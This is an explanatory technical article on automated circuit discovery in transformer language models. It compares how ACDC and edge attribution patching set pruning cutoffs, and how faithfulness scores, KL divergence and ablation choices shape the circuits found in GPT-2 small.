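# Pruning thresholds and faithfulness in automated circuit discovery

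## Circuits, cutoffs and faithfulness scores

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks run. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the task is narrow, such as picking the right name at the end of a sentence or the right form of a verb. A discovery method scores or tests the network's connections, discards most of them and returns the rest. Researchers call what remains a circuit and claim that it is enough to reproduce what the whole network does on that task.

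Every method of this kind needs a cutoff to determine which connections stay. A lenient cutoff leaves a large circuit that behaves much like the full network, while a strict one leaves a circuit that is small enough for a person to study but may no longer behave like the network. The experiments most relevant to this trade-off, from 2023 onwards, concern ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refinement of EAP that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG). These methods score connections differently, but they represent the network in the same way, and researchers judge them with the same few measurements.

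### The network as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A transformer computes the logits by passing the tokens through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the circuits literature, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position.

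All of these components take their input from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their output to it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG, explains that the input to any component is therefore the sum of the outputs of all the components before it. So one can draw each head and each MLP as a node, with an edge to every later node. Each edge represents one term in one of these sums. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input tokens to the logits.

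Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Most of these edges come from treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs, each with its own incoming edges. The query and key together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what it passes on. With a single input per head, the same model has 11,611 edges.

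### A prompt and its corrupted twin

The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task for which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

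To isolate the components that perform this task, researchers pair the clean input with a corrupted input, a matched prompt without the cue that determines the answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", and leave the grammar and the shopping trip the same. No name then occurs twice, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.

The choice of corrupted input determines what an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several corruptions of an IOI sentence. If the new names keep the old pattern (Alice and Bob, then Alice again), the comparison identifies where the model represents which names are present. If the new names break the pattern, it identifies components that respond to the repetition itself. The experiment misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts,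 such as a head that only registers that some name should come next, however much the model relies on it.

The experiments also repeatedly use two other tasks, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced Greater-Than, in which the model should complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. In subject–verb agreement, the model should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", and the corrupted input replaces "keys" with "key".

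### Patching one edge

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the edge from head A to a later head B matters for the IOI prompt. The usual tool is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, describes as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output). For an edge it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and store the output of every node.
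2. Run it on the clean sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
3. Run it on the clean sentence again, but in B's input swap A's output for the one stored in step 1. Every other node still receives A's ordinary output.

If the preference for "Mary" collapses in the third run, the edge carried something the task needs. If nothing changes, the edge is a candidate for removal. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of an edge E as

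|L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)|

where L is whatever quantity the researcher measures on the output, e_corr is the edge's activation on the corrupted prompt, and "do" marks a forced replacement. The procedure is exact, and it is slow, since each of the 32,491 edges needs a forward pass of its own.

One can also patch in the other direction, putting clean activations into a corrupted run, as *PatchLens* does. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions give different information. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are enough to restore it. The difference matters most when a network has redundant components. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting only one changes nothing, because the other still works.

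In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the correct name to the output only after an ablation has disabled the heads that normally do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component's measured effect was much smaller but still detectable. A low score for a single edge is therefore weak evidence that the edge does nothing, and a cutoff applied to edges one at a time has the same weakness.

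### Testing a whole circuit

To test a circuit, the researcher patches every edge outside it at once. Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node v to

Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

where the sum runs over all edges e from an earlier node u into v. The switch i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted input. With every switch at 1 this is the ordinary clean run, and with every switch at 0 it is the corrupted run. In between, z_u need not equal its value in the ordinary clean run, because u may itself have received some corrupted inputs. Errors can therefore travel through the circuit and grow.

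Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information in it. The three common varieties are corrupted-input, zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may depend on the activation's usual average as a constant offset. They use mean ablation instead, which substitutes the average over a reference set of prompts and so erases what varies across the set while preserving what is constant. Their reference set consists of sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over real IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. The choice of ablation can change a circuit's score considerably.

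### Faithfulness and KL divergence

The next step is to measure the circuit's performance. For IOI the standard measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 4.0 means the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John" (e⁴ ≈ 55). Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement have many right answers, so for those tasks Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.

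Logits and probabilities run on different scales, so a comparison across tasks needs a common one. Normalised faithfulness provides it:

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's result on clean inputs, b′ is its result on corrupted inputs, and m is the circuit's result. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the corrupted run has 0, and the circuit reaches 3.4, then the circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 0)/(4.0 − 0) = 0.85. The IOI baselines in Hanna and colleagues' experiments are similar, at 3.80 for the full model and 0.03 for the corrupted run.

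A score of 0 means different things on different tasks. In IOI, the corrupted run has almost no preference between the names, so a circuit with no preference scores about 0. In subject–verb agreement, the corrupted prompt pushes the model towards the opposite answer, and the clean and corrupted baselines are 0.16 and −0.16. A circuit with no preference between singular and plural therefore scores 0.5, which could be mistaken for partial success.

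Faithfulness scores can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. A circuit that omits these heads can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, so a score of 1.2 indicates a departure from the model's behaviour, as a score of 0.8 does.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem. It compares the model's full next-token distribution, P, with the circuit's, Q, by summing P · log(P/Q) over all tokens. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a circuit cannot overshoot. If the model gave "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.09 (with natural logarithms). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, favors KL divergence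 partly for this reason and partly because it needs no list of right and wrong answers.

KL divergence has no natural scale, so a limit that is strict for one task may be lax for another. Conmy and colleagues measured two circuits that had been found by hand, using both a task metric and KL divergence. The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11, and a KL divergence of 0.44. The Greater-Than circuit had a probability difference of 72%, which is 86% of the model's 84%, and a KL divergence of 0.078. The circuits' shares of the model's score are about seven percentage points apart, but their KL divergences differ by a factor of more than five.

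### Why size has to come with the score

The full model is a circuit with perfect faithfulness on every task. If all the edges are kept, nothing is ablated, so m equals b, faithfulness is exactly 1 and the KL divergence is exactly 0. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this trivial solution also passes the test of completeness, meaning that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. But it explains nothing, because the goal is to find the few edges that matter.

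A faithfulness score of 0.9 means little without the number of edges kept. It would be striking for a circuit with 300 of 32,491 edges but nearly worthless for one with 30,000. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. A faithfulness curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting faithfulness against the number of edges kept, and each cutoff corresponds to one point on the curve.

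### Three ways to cut

One way to set the cutoff is to limit the damage that any single removal may do. ACDC, for example, removes an edge if the removal raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ (tau). The researcher chooses τ but doesn't directly set the size or faithfulness of the resulting circuit. Because the limit applies to each edge separately, small losses can accumulate. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0005 add up to 0.5, which is more than the entire divergence of the hand-found IOI circuit.

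EAP, as Syed and colleagues defined it, fixes the circuit's size instead. It scores every edge, sorts the scores and keeps the top n. Only the order of the scores matters, so the scale of the metric, whether KL divergence or logits, has no effect. But the rule doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, and 200 edges may be plenty for one task and far too few for another.

The third possibility is to fix the faithfulness and let the size vary. When Hanna and colleagues compare circuits across tasks, they use the smallest circuit they have found for each task that is at least 85% faithful. Some other method has to produce the candidate circuits, and "smallest" means the smallest of those candidates, since nobody can check every subgraph of a graph this large. The result also depends on every choice that went into the faithfulness score, and the 85% threshold is a convention that doesn't correspond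 to any particular change in the circuit.

### Comparing circuits with each other

Changing the cutoff changes the circuit. The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap by dividing the number of edges they share by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have 140 distinct edges between them, so their index is 60/140, or 0.43. A difference in size alone can lower the index. If one ranking yields a circuit of 50 edges at a strict cutoff and one of 200 at a lenient cutoff, the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one, but the index is only 0.25.

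A circuit that earlier researchers traced by hand can serve as a reference, and the usual summary of how well a method recovers it is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in their version of the IOI circuit, out of 32,923 in the full graph. Suppose a cutoff keeps 500 edges, 400 of which are in the reference. The method has then found 38% of the reference edges and wrongly included 0.3% of the others. Those two percentages give one point on the curve, and other cutoffs give the rest. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that ranks every reference edge above every other edge, and about 0.5 for random guessing.

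The curve covers all cutoffs, so a method can score very well on it without showing the researcher which cutoff to use. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-found circuits used as references probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

GPT-2 small has two edge totals, 32,491 and 32,923. The difference of 432 is three for each of the 144 heads, which suggests that ACDC's code also counts three extra links inside each head, one each for the query, key and value. Miller and colleagues found the same mismatch between ACDC's code and their own library, AutoCircuit. They compared the proportion of edges kept, because the underlying graphs were equivalent but the counts were not.

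Larger discrepancies arise within a single paper. Conmy and colleagues did not separate queries, keys and values in their best-known picture of the IOI circuit, but they did in most of their other experiments. Each edge into a head becomes three when these are separated, so a circuit of 100 edges can amount to as many as 300 in the finer graph.

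## ACDC: removing edges that cost less than a threshold

ACDC automates what researchers used to do by hand. They would patch one connection, see whether the output changed, and discard the connection if it didn't. Conmy and colleagues turned this into a search over the whole graph with a single setting, the threshold τ. Several weaknesses of the resulting circuits are apparent from the pruning rule alone.

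### The algorithm

ACDC needs the model's graph G, a set of clean prompts with their corrupted partners, and a value for τ. Let H be the circuit as it shrinks, and let D(H) be the KL divergence between the full model's output and H's output, averaged over the prompts. The search runs as follows:

1. Set H equal to G, so that every edge is present and D(H) is 0.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
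3. Take the first node and try its incoming edges one at a time. For each edge, form H_new by removing that edge from H, run the model with corrupted activations on all the edges that H_new lacks, and measure D(H_new).
4. If D(H_new) − D(H) < τ, replace H with H_new, which removes the edge for good. Otherwise leave H as it was.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining node, then return H.

Step 4 compares the new circuit with the current one, which may already lack thousands of edges. Suppose τ is 0.004 and earlier removals have brought the divergence to 0.120. If removing the next edge gives 0.123, the rise is 0.003, so ACDC removes the edge and 0.123 becomes the new baseline. If removing the following edge would give 0.130, the rise is 0.007, so ACDC keeps that edge. At any positive τ, ACDC also removes an edge if doing so lowers the divergence, because the rise is negative.

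Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it has already decided which of a node's outgoing edges to keep by the time it reaches that node. If it kept none, nothing the node computes can reach the output, so removing the node's incoming edges changes the metric by exactly 0 and ACDC removes them all. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has more than 400 incoming edges, all of which are removed if the head loses its connection to the output.

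Because ACDC averages the divergence over prompts, it can remove an edge that matters on only a few of them. If removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.15 on one prompt out of 50 and has no effect on the other 49, the average increase is 0.003, so ACDC removes the edge at τ = 0.004.

### What τ guarantees

Every accepted removal raises the divergence by less than τ, and a rejected one leaves it unchanged. The final divergence is therefore the sum of the accepted rises. If H_j is the circuit after the j-th removal and ACDC removes k edges in total, then

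D(H_k) = Σ [D(H_j) − D(H_(j−1))] < kτ

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k, and D(H_0) = 0 because H_0 is the full model. No stronger guarantee follows from the rule, and for a model like GPT-2 small this one is useless. With τ = 0.01 and 32,000 removed edges, the bound is 320. A circuit that ignored its prompt and gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8. To guarantee a divergence below 0.44, the figure for the hand-found IOI circuit, a researcher would have to set τ to about 0.000014.

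In practice, most removals barely raise the divergence and some lower it, so the actual total is much smaller than the bound. Conmy and colleagues report figures for the docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs has to supply the right variable name in the description of a Python function. The graph has 1,377 edges. At τ = 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 of them, which gives a bound of 5.6, and the measured divergence was 0.33. At τ = 0.095, it removed 1,343, which gives a bound of 128, and the measured divergence was 1.2. Making τ 19 times larger made the divergence less than four times larger, so researchers can't estimate the divergence from the threshold, even roughly, and have to measure it on the finished circuit.

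Divergence can also accumulate abruptly. If a graph has twenty edges, and removing each one adds 0.04 to the divergence regardless of which others are removed, then at τ = 0.05 ACDC removes all twenty. This adds 0.80 to the divergence, nearly twice the divergence of the hand-found IOI circuit. At τ = 0.03, it removes none. A researcher who could accept an increase of 0.40 would want to remove ten edges, but no value of τ produces that circuit, because the rule treats edges with equal effects alike. A small change in τ can therefore cause a large jump in both size and faithfulness, and the jump is weak evidence of how important any single edge is.

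### Redundant edges and the order of testing

The effect of removing an edge usually depends on which other edges remain. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. When ACDC tests the first, removing it doesn't change the model's output because the second still supplies the information, so ACDC removes it. Removing the second would then change the output substantially, so ACDC keeps it. Which of the two edges appears in the circuit therefore depends only on the order in which ACDC tests them.

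Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to demonstrate this. Its MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1 and 0 if neither does, so the MLP acts as an OR gate. On a prompt where both heads output 1, ACDC recovered only one of the gate's two inputs. The circuit it returned gives the right output on that prompt, but a reader would conclude that the other head plays no part. Conmy and colleagues note that this toy case has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which improvements would help most in real language models.

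The published algorithm doesn't specify the order in which ACDC tests the edges into a node. By default the code goes from later layers to earlier ones. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they also visited the heads in each layer by increasing index, even though the index numbers are arbitrary labels.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this arbitrary choice matters. They ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 several times with τ fixed at 0.00398, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. On average, the circuits had 353 edges and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 90.75% of prompts. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one. Any two circuits probably shared more than 174 edges, since that count includes only edges that survived every run. Still, about half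 the edges in an average circuit depended on the order of the heads, which has nothing to do with IOI.

The instability was much greater under zero ablation. With the same τ, the average circuit grew to 2,195 edges and its accuracy fell slightly, to 87.5%. The runs shared 302 of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one of them.

### Why kept edges stay and circuits need not be nested

ACDC tests each edge once and never rechecks the edges it keeps, even though later removals can make them useless. Suppose ACDC keeps the edge from head A to head B because removing it would worsen the metric by more than τ. It later reaches A and removes all of A's incoming edges, because each removal worsens the metric by less than τ. Together, these removals leave A with only corrupted inputs, so it produces its corrupted output. The edge from A to B then carries exactly what it would carry if ACDC had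 removed it, but it remains in the circuit.

Deleting every edge that no longer lies on a path from the input can catch this case, and it leaves the circuit's output unchanged. Conmy and colleagues did this for one of their IOI circuits. This clean-up doesn't catch an edge that still receives some clean information but whose removal now has little effect on the metric.

A second pass over the remaining edges would find more of these. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) analyse greedy searches that remove a component whenever the remaining circuit still passes a test of faithfulness. They prove that one pass guarantees only a weak form of minimality, in which at least one component is indispensable. If the search repeats its passes until it can remove nothing more, every remaining component is indispensable on its own. However, the number of tests can then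 grow with the square of the graph's size, reaching about a billion for GPT-2 small in the worst case.

Their test also differs from ACDC's in that it can limit the circuit's total divergence, however many passes the search makes. ACDC limits only the increase from each removal, so every extra pass would allow the total to rise further.

Repeated passes still miss edges that are removable only as a pair. If two edges make opposite contributions that cancel, removing both doesn't disturb the output, but removing either one alone does, so each fails the test and both stay. Hadad and colleagues give a small logic circuit in which three components each appear essential, but two of them can be removed together.

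Because the effect of removing an edge depends on context, lowering τ does not necessarily give the same circuit with some edges added. Suppose two edges, p and q, are partly redundant, and ACDC tests p first. Removing p alone worsens the metric by 0.02, removing q alone worsens it by 0.001, and removing both worsens it by 0.5.

- At τ = 0.05, p goes. Removing q would now cost 0.48, so q stays.
- At τ = 0.01, p stays, because 0.02 is above the threshold. Removing q costs only 0.001, so q goes.

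The two circuits are the same size but share no edges. Once two runs decide differently about one edge, they test all later edges against different circuits, so either run may keep an edge that the other removes. A researcher who wants circuits at ten thresholds therefore has to run ACDC ten times.

Later methods can avoid some of these problems. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a search over model components that tries eight random deletion orders at each threshold and returns the smallest circuit. The search also keeps every component that belonged to the circuit at the previous threshold, so its circuits are always nested. Its threshold is a target for the whole circuit's score instead of a limit on each removal.

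### Recovering five known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC identifies the right edges by running it at many values of τ on five tasks with reference circuits. Earlier researchers had traced three of the circuits by hand: IOI (1,041 edges), Greater-Than (262) and docstring (37). The other two belong to toy transformers made with tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One program computes the proportion of a given character in a string (10 edges), and the other reverses a list (15 edges).

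In the experiment, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they adapted for circuits. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to rank the components and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They produced a ROC curve for each method by varying ACDC's threshold τ, SP's penalty and HISP's cutoff.

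They also varied the metric. In one set of runs each method tried to keep the KL divergence low. In the other it tried to preserve the task's own score, such as the logit difference for IOI, so ACDC removed an edge if that score fell by less than τ. The areas under the curves, with corrupted-input ablation, were:

| Task | ACDC, KL | SP, KL | HISP, KL | ACDC, task score | SP, task score | HISP, task score |
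|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| tracr, proportion | – | – | – | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| tracr, reverse | – | – | – | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

The tracr models output numbers or lists instead of probabilities, so KL divergence doesn't apply to them. On the three language tasks, ACDC had the largest area with KL divergence. Comparing edges puts SP and HISP at a disadvantage because they choose nodes, but ACDC also led on all three tasks when Conmy and colleagues scored the recovery of nodes. When the task score replaced KL divergence, ACDC's area fell from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than, slightly worse than random guessing, and from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI, while the areas for SP and HISP changed much less.

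The removal rule explains part of the difference. When ACDC uses logit difference as its metric, it removes any edge whose removal increases the logit difference, however large the increase. It therefore discards edges that suppress the correct answer, whereas KL divergence penalises the increase for moving the output away from the full model's.

Conmy and colleagues tried to fix the logit-difference version of ACDC by matching the circuit's score to the full model's instead of maximising the circuit's score. This was unstable, and in one run of an early version on IOI, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the circuit's score is above the model's, the modified rule removes helpful components that it would otherwise keep, so the result depends even more on the order of testing. Another variant, which limited the size of the change in either direction, did even worse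 on IOI.

Changing the ablation also had large effects. When zeros replaced corrupted activations, ACDC's area under the KL curve fell to 0.906 on docstring, 0.701 on Greater-Than and 0.539 on IOI. Zero ablation had the opposite effect on the tracr models, where it recovered both circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues did not find this surprising, because almost all the weights and activations in those models are already zero. Miller and colleagues later re-examined the compiled models with the choice of ablation in mind.

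The paper's conclusion describes the algorithms as "very sensitive to hyperparameter and metric choice", with varied and non-robust performance in some settings. The areas in the table support that description, and they already cover a range of thresholds. Choosing a single τ adds further variation.

### Individual circuits at particular thresholds

The best-known ACDC result is a Greater-Than circuit of 68 edges, out of about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component in their account. Conmy and colleagues obtained it with τ = 0.01585 and the task's own score, a difference in probability. That threshold allows each removal to lower the score by about 1.6 percentage points, so it isn't comparable with a threshold on KL divergence.

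The same metric gave an area of 0.461 over the full sweep, so one threshold can evidently produce a circuit with no false edges on a task where the method as a whole does no better than chance. The circuit is also missing at least 194 of the 262 edges in the reference. That total depends on a judgement about which edges to include. The original account of Greater-Than included every earlier connection to the queries of certain middle-layer heads, which would have made up more than half of the circuit, but Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLPs.

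On the IOI task, ACDC found nine heads at τ = 0.0575, using a graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. The run used 50 prompts built from one sentence template and took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. In another IOI run, at τ = 0.00398 and on a finer graph that did separate queries, keys and values, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges.

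With the smaller threshold, ACDC found negative heads, which lower the model's preference for the correct name. Two of them, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, appear in the 443-edge circuit but not in the nine-head one. When ACDC used logit difference as its metric, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold. The 443-edge circuit also contains heads that the hand analysis had not identified. Comparing the circuit with the reference can't show whether these are false positives or real contributors that the earlier researchers overlooked.

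At τ = 0.0575, the circuit contains only familiar heads and misses a whole class of components that lower the model's score for the correct answer. The larger circuit found at a lower threshold is more complete but much harder to interpret.

Conmy and colleagues measured several circuits for the docstring task, including the 37-edge circuit that the original researchers had proposed but could not test because they lacked software for editing individual edges. A positive logit difference means that the circuit favours the correct variable name.

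| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-found heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067, zero ablation | 177 | 3.35 | −2.90 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Hand-found edges (the reference) | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
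| ACDC on KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

On the Docstring task, ACDC at τ = 0.095 found a 34-edge circuit very close to the reference circuit in both size and edges. But neither circuit performs the task under this ablation. The reference has a logit difference of −1.6, so on average it gives a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, and ACDC's circuit does the same. ACDC had its best area under the ROC curve on Docstring, 0.982, but this score is poor evidence of faithfulness because it measures agreement with an unfaithful reference. The circuit that ACDC found at τ = 0.005 has seven times as many edges as the reference and behaves far more like the model.

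### Induction and the reset network

Conmy and colleagues ran one experiment without reference circuits. They studied induction in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. In induction, if token A is followed by B earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. They used 40 sequences of 300 tokens from a collection of web text and measured only the predictions of the repeated B. They ran each method at a range of settings, with KL divergence as the search metric, and plotted every circuit's loss on a test set against its number of edges. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct token, so lower is better.

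The full graph has only 305 edges, and the plot showed circuits with up to 120. With corrupted-input ablation, ACDC produced all the frontier circuits with more than 20 edges, meaning those for which no other circuit in the comparison had both fewer edges and a lower loss. Conmy and colleagues call this advantage slight. ACDC had no such lead below 20 edges, so the ranking of the methods depends on how small a circuit the researcher wants.

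At τ = 0.5623, ACDC recovered the two second-layer heads that carry out induction and a first-layer head that supplies them with information about the previous token. That threshold is about 140 times the one needed for the negative heads in IOI. Both thresholds are limits on KL divergence, so the difference comes from the models and tasks, and a value of τ that works on one task offers little guidance for another.

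A low loss could still mislead if the search were flexible enough to assemble the behaviour from unrelated parts. To test this, Conmy and colleagues built a reset network by shuffling the weights inside each layer's attention heads and, in models with MLPs, the MLP biases. Shuffling destroys the model's ability to do the task but leaves general properties, such as the average size of the activations, mostly unchanged. They then ran each method on the reset network, using the original network's output as the target. The reset network has no induction mechanism, so any circuit that appears to reproduce the behaviour is an artefact of the search.

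All the methods did much better on the trained network than on the reset one, which indicates they respond to real structure. But HISP and SP also made progress on the reset network under zero ablation, and SP did so to some extent with corrupted activations. ACDC was less prone to this on the induction task. Across the wider set of tasks, zero ablation generally made false circuits easier to find, so Conmy and colleagues recommend against it.

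Opinions of ACDC have varied with the experiments people considered. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in a set of university course notes titled *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, call its results relatively poor and credit the ACDC paper mainly with the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and tested against known circuits. They cite an average area of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for SP, but these figures come from an earlier version of the paper. In the final version, ACDC leads on KL divergence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chose ACDC over the faster methods that followed it because its circuits kept far more of the model's accuracy than EAP-IG circuits of the same size, except in the smaller models.

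## Edge attribution patching: keeping the top-scoring edges

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests and repeats the whole search for each new threshold. Syed and colleagues replaced these tests with an estimate based on gradients, which describe how quickly a chosen quantity would change if each activation changed slightly. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients starting from the output. It then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

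### From one test per edge to one gradient

The estimate is a form of attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating a patch as a small change to the network, so that a linear approximation can predict its effect. Let L be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let e be the activation on one edge. The first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run is

L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) ≈ L(x_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

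where ∂L/∂e is the gradient at e_clean. Subtracting L(x_clean) from both sides leaves the true effect of patching the edge on the left and the estimate on the right. The edge's EAP score is the absolute value of that estimate, averaged over a set of prompt pairs.

Suppose a head's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted one, a difference of (−2, 0.5). If the gradient of the logit difference is (0.3, −0.2), its dot product with this difference is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7. EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.7, and gives the edge a score of 0.7.

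A single backward pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of its incoming edges. A small change to any one of those edges changes the sum by the same amount, so they all share the gradient of the node's input. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate becomes

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

GPT-2 small has 157 possible sources of edges (the embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 inputs that can receive them. Once the three passes have produced these outputs and gradients, scoring each of the 32,491 edges takes only a multiplication and a sum. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so EAP needs the equivalent of about four forward passes per prompt pair, while testing each edge separately needs more than 32,000.

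ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth as exponential in the 2023 version of their paper, but ACDC does need far more passes than edge attribution patching.

### Why KL divergence gives no ranking

Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for ACDC, but EAP can't use it. On the clean run the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient there is zero.

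If the model gives token i a probability of P_i and the circuit gives it Q_i, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the circuit's logit for that token is Q_i − P_i. EAP takes its gradient on the clean run, before any ablation, so Q equals P and all these derivatives are 0. The backward pass multiplies them by further derivatives, so every edge gets a score of 0, however important it is.

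For example, suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and patching an edge would lower the logit difference by 1. The patch would raise the KL divergence by about 0.095, but EAP estimates 0 because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero on the clean input. Hanna and colleagues point out that the gradient is not zero on a blend of the clean and corrupted inputs, which is why EAP-IG can use KL divergence.

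Syed and colleagues used each task's own score instead. Unlike ACDC with the same metric, EAP can retain components that suppress the correct answer, because it ranks edges by the absolute value of their estimated effects. In the IOI circuit, edges from the negative name movers, which suppress the correct name, had an average estimate of +0.31, so patching them would raise the logit difference.

### Nested circuits and disconnected edges

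EAP computes all its scores on the intact model, so removing one edge never changes another edge's score. The ranking is the same at every cutoff, so the top 100 edges are all among the top 200. Unlike ACDC, EAP therefore gives nested circuits of every size from one run, and its scores don't depend on an arbitrary testing order.

However, scoring edges separately ignores how they interact. Two redundant edges can both score near zero, and EAP then drops both, whereas ACDC would keep whichever it tested second. More accurate estimates wouldn't solve this, because patching either edge alone has little effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore caution that even circuits built from exact activation-patching scores may be less accurate than ACDC's.

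The top n edges may also not form a connected circuit. As in ACDC's circuits, an edge from head A to head B is useless if no other edge in the circuit leads into A or if none leads out of B. Hanna and colleagues delete such edges before testing a circuit, so a cutoff of n can leave far fewer than n edges, as happened on subject–verb agreement.

They therefore replaced the plain top-n rule with a greedy search, which starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This gives every node a path to the output, although some may still lack one from the input. The greedy search produced more faithful circuits than the top-n rule, so the selection rule affects faithfulness even when the scores and n stay the same.

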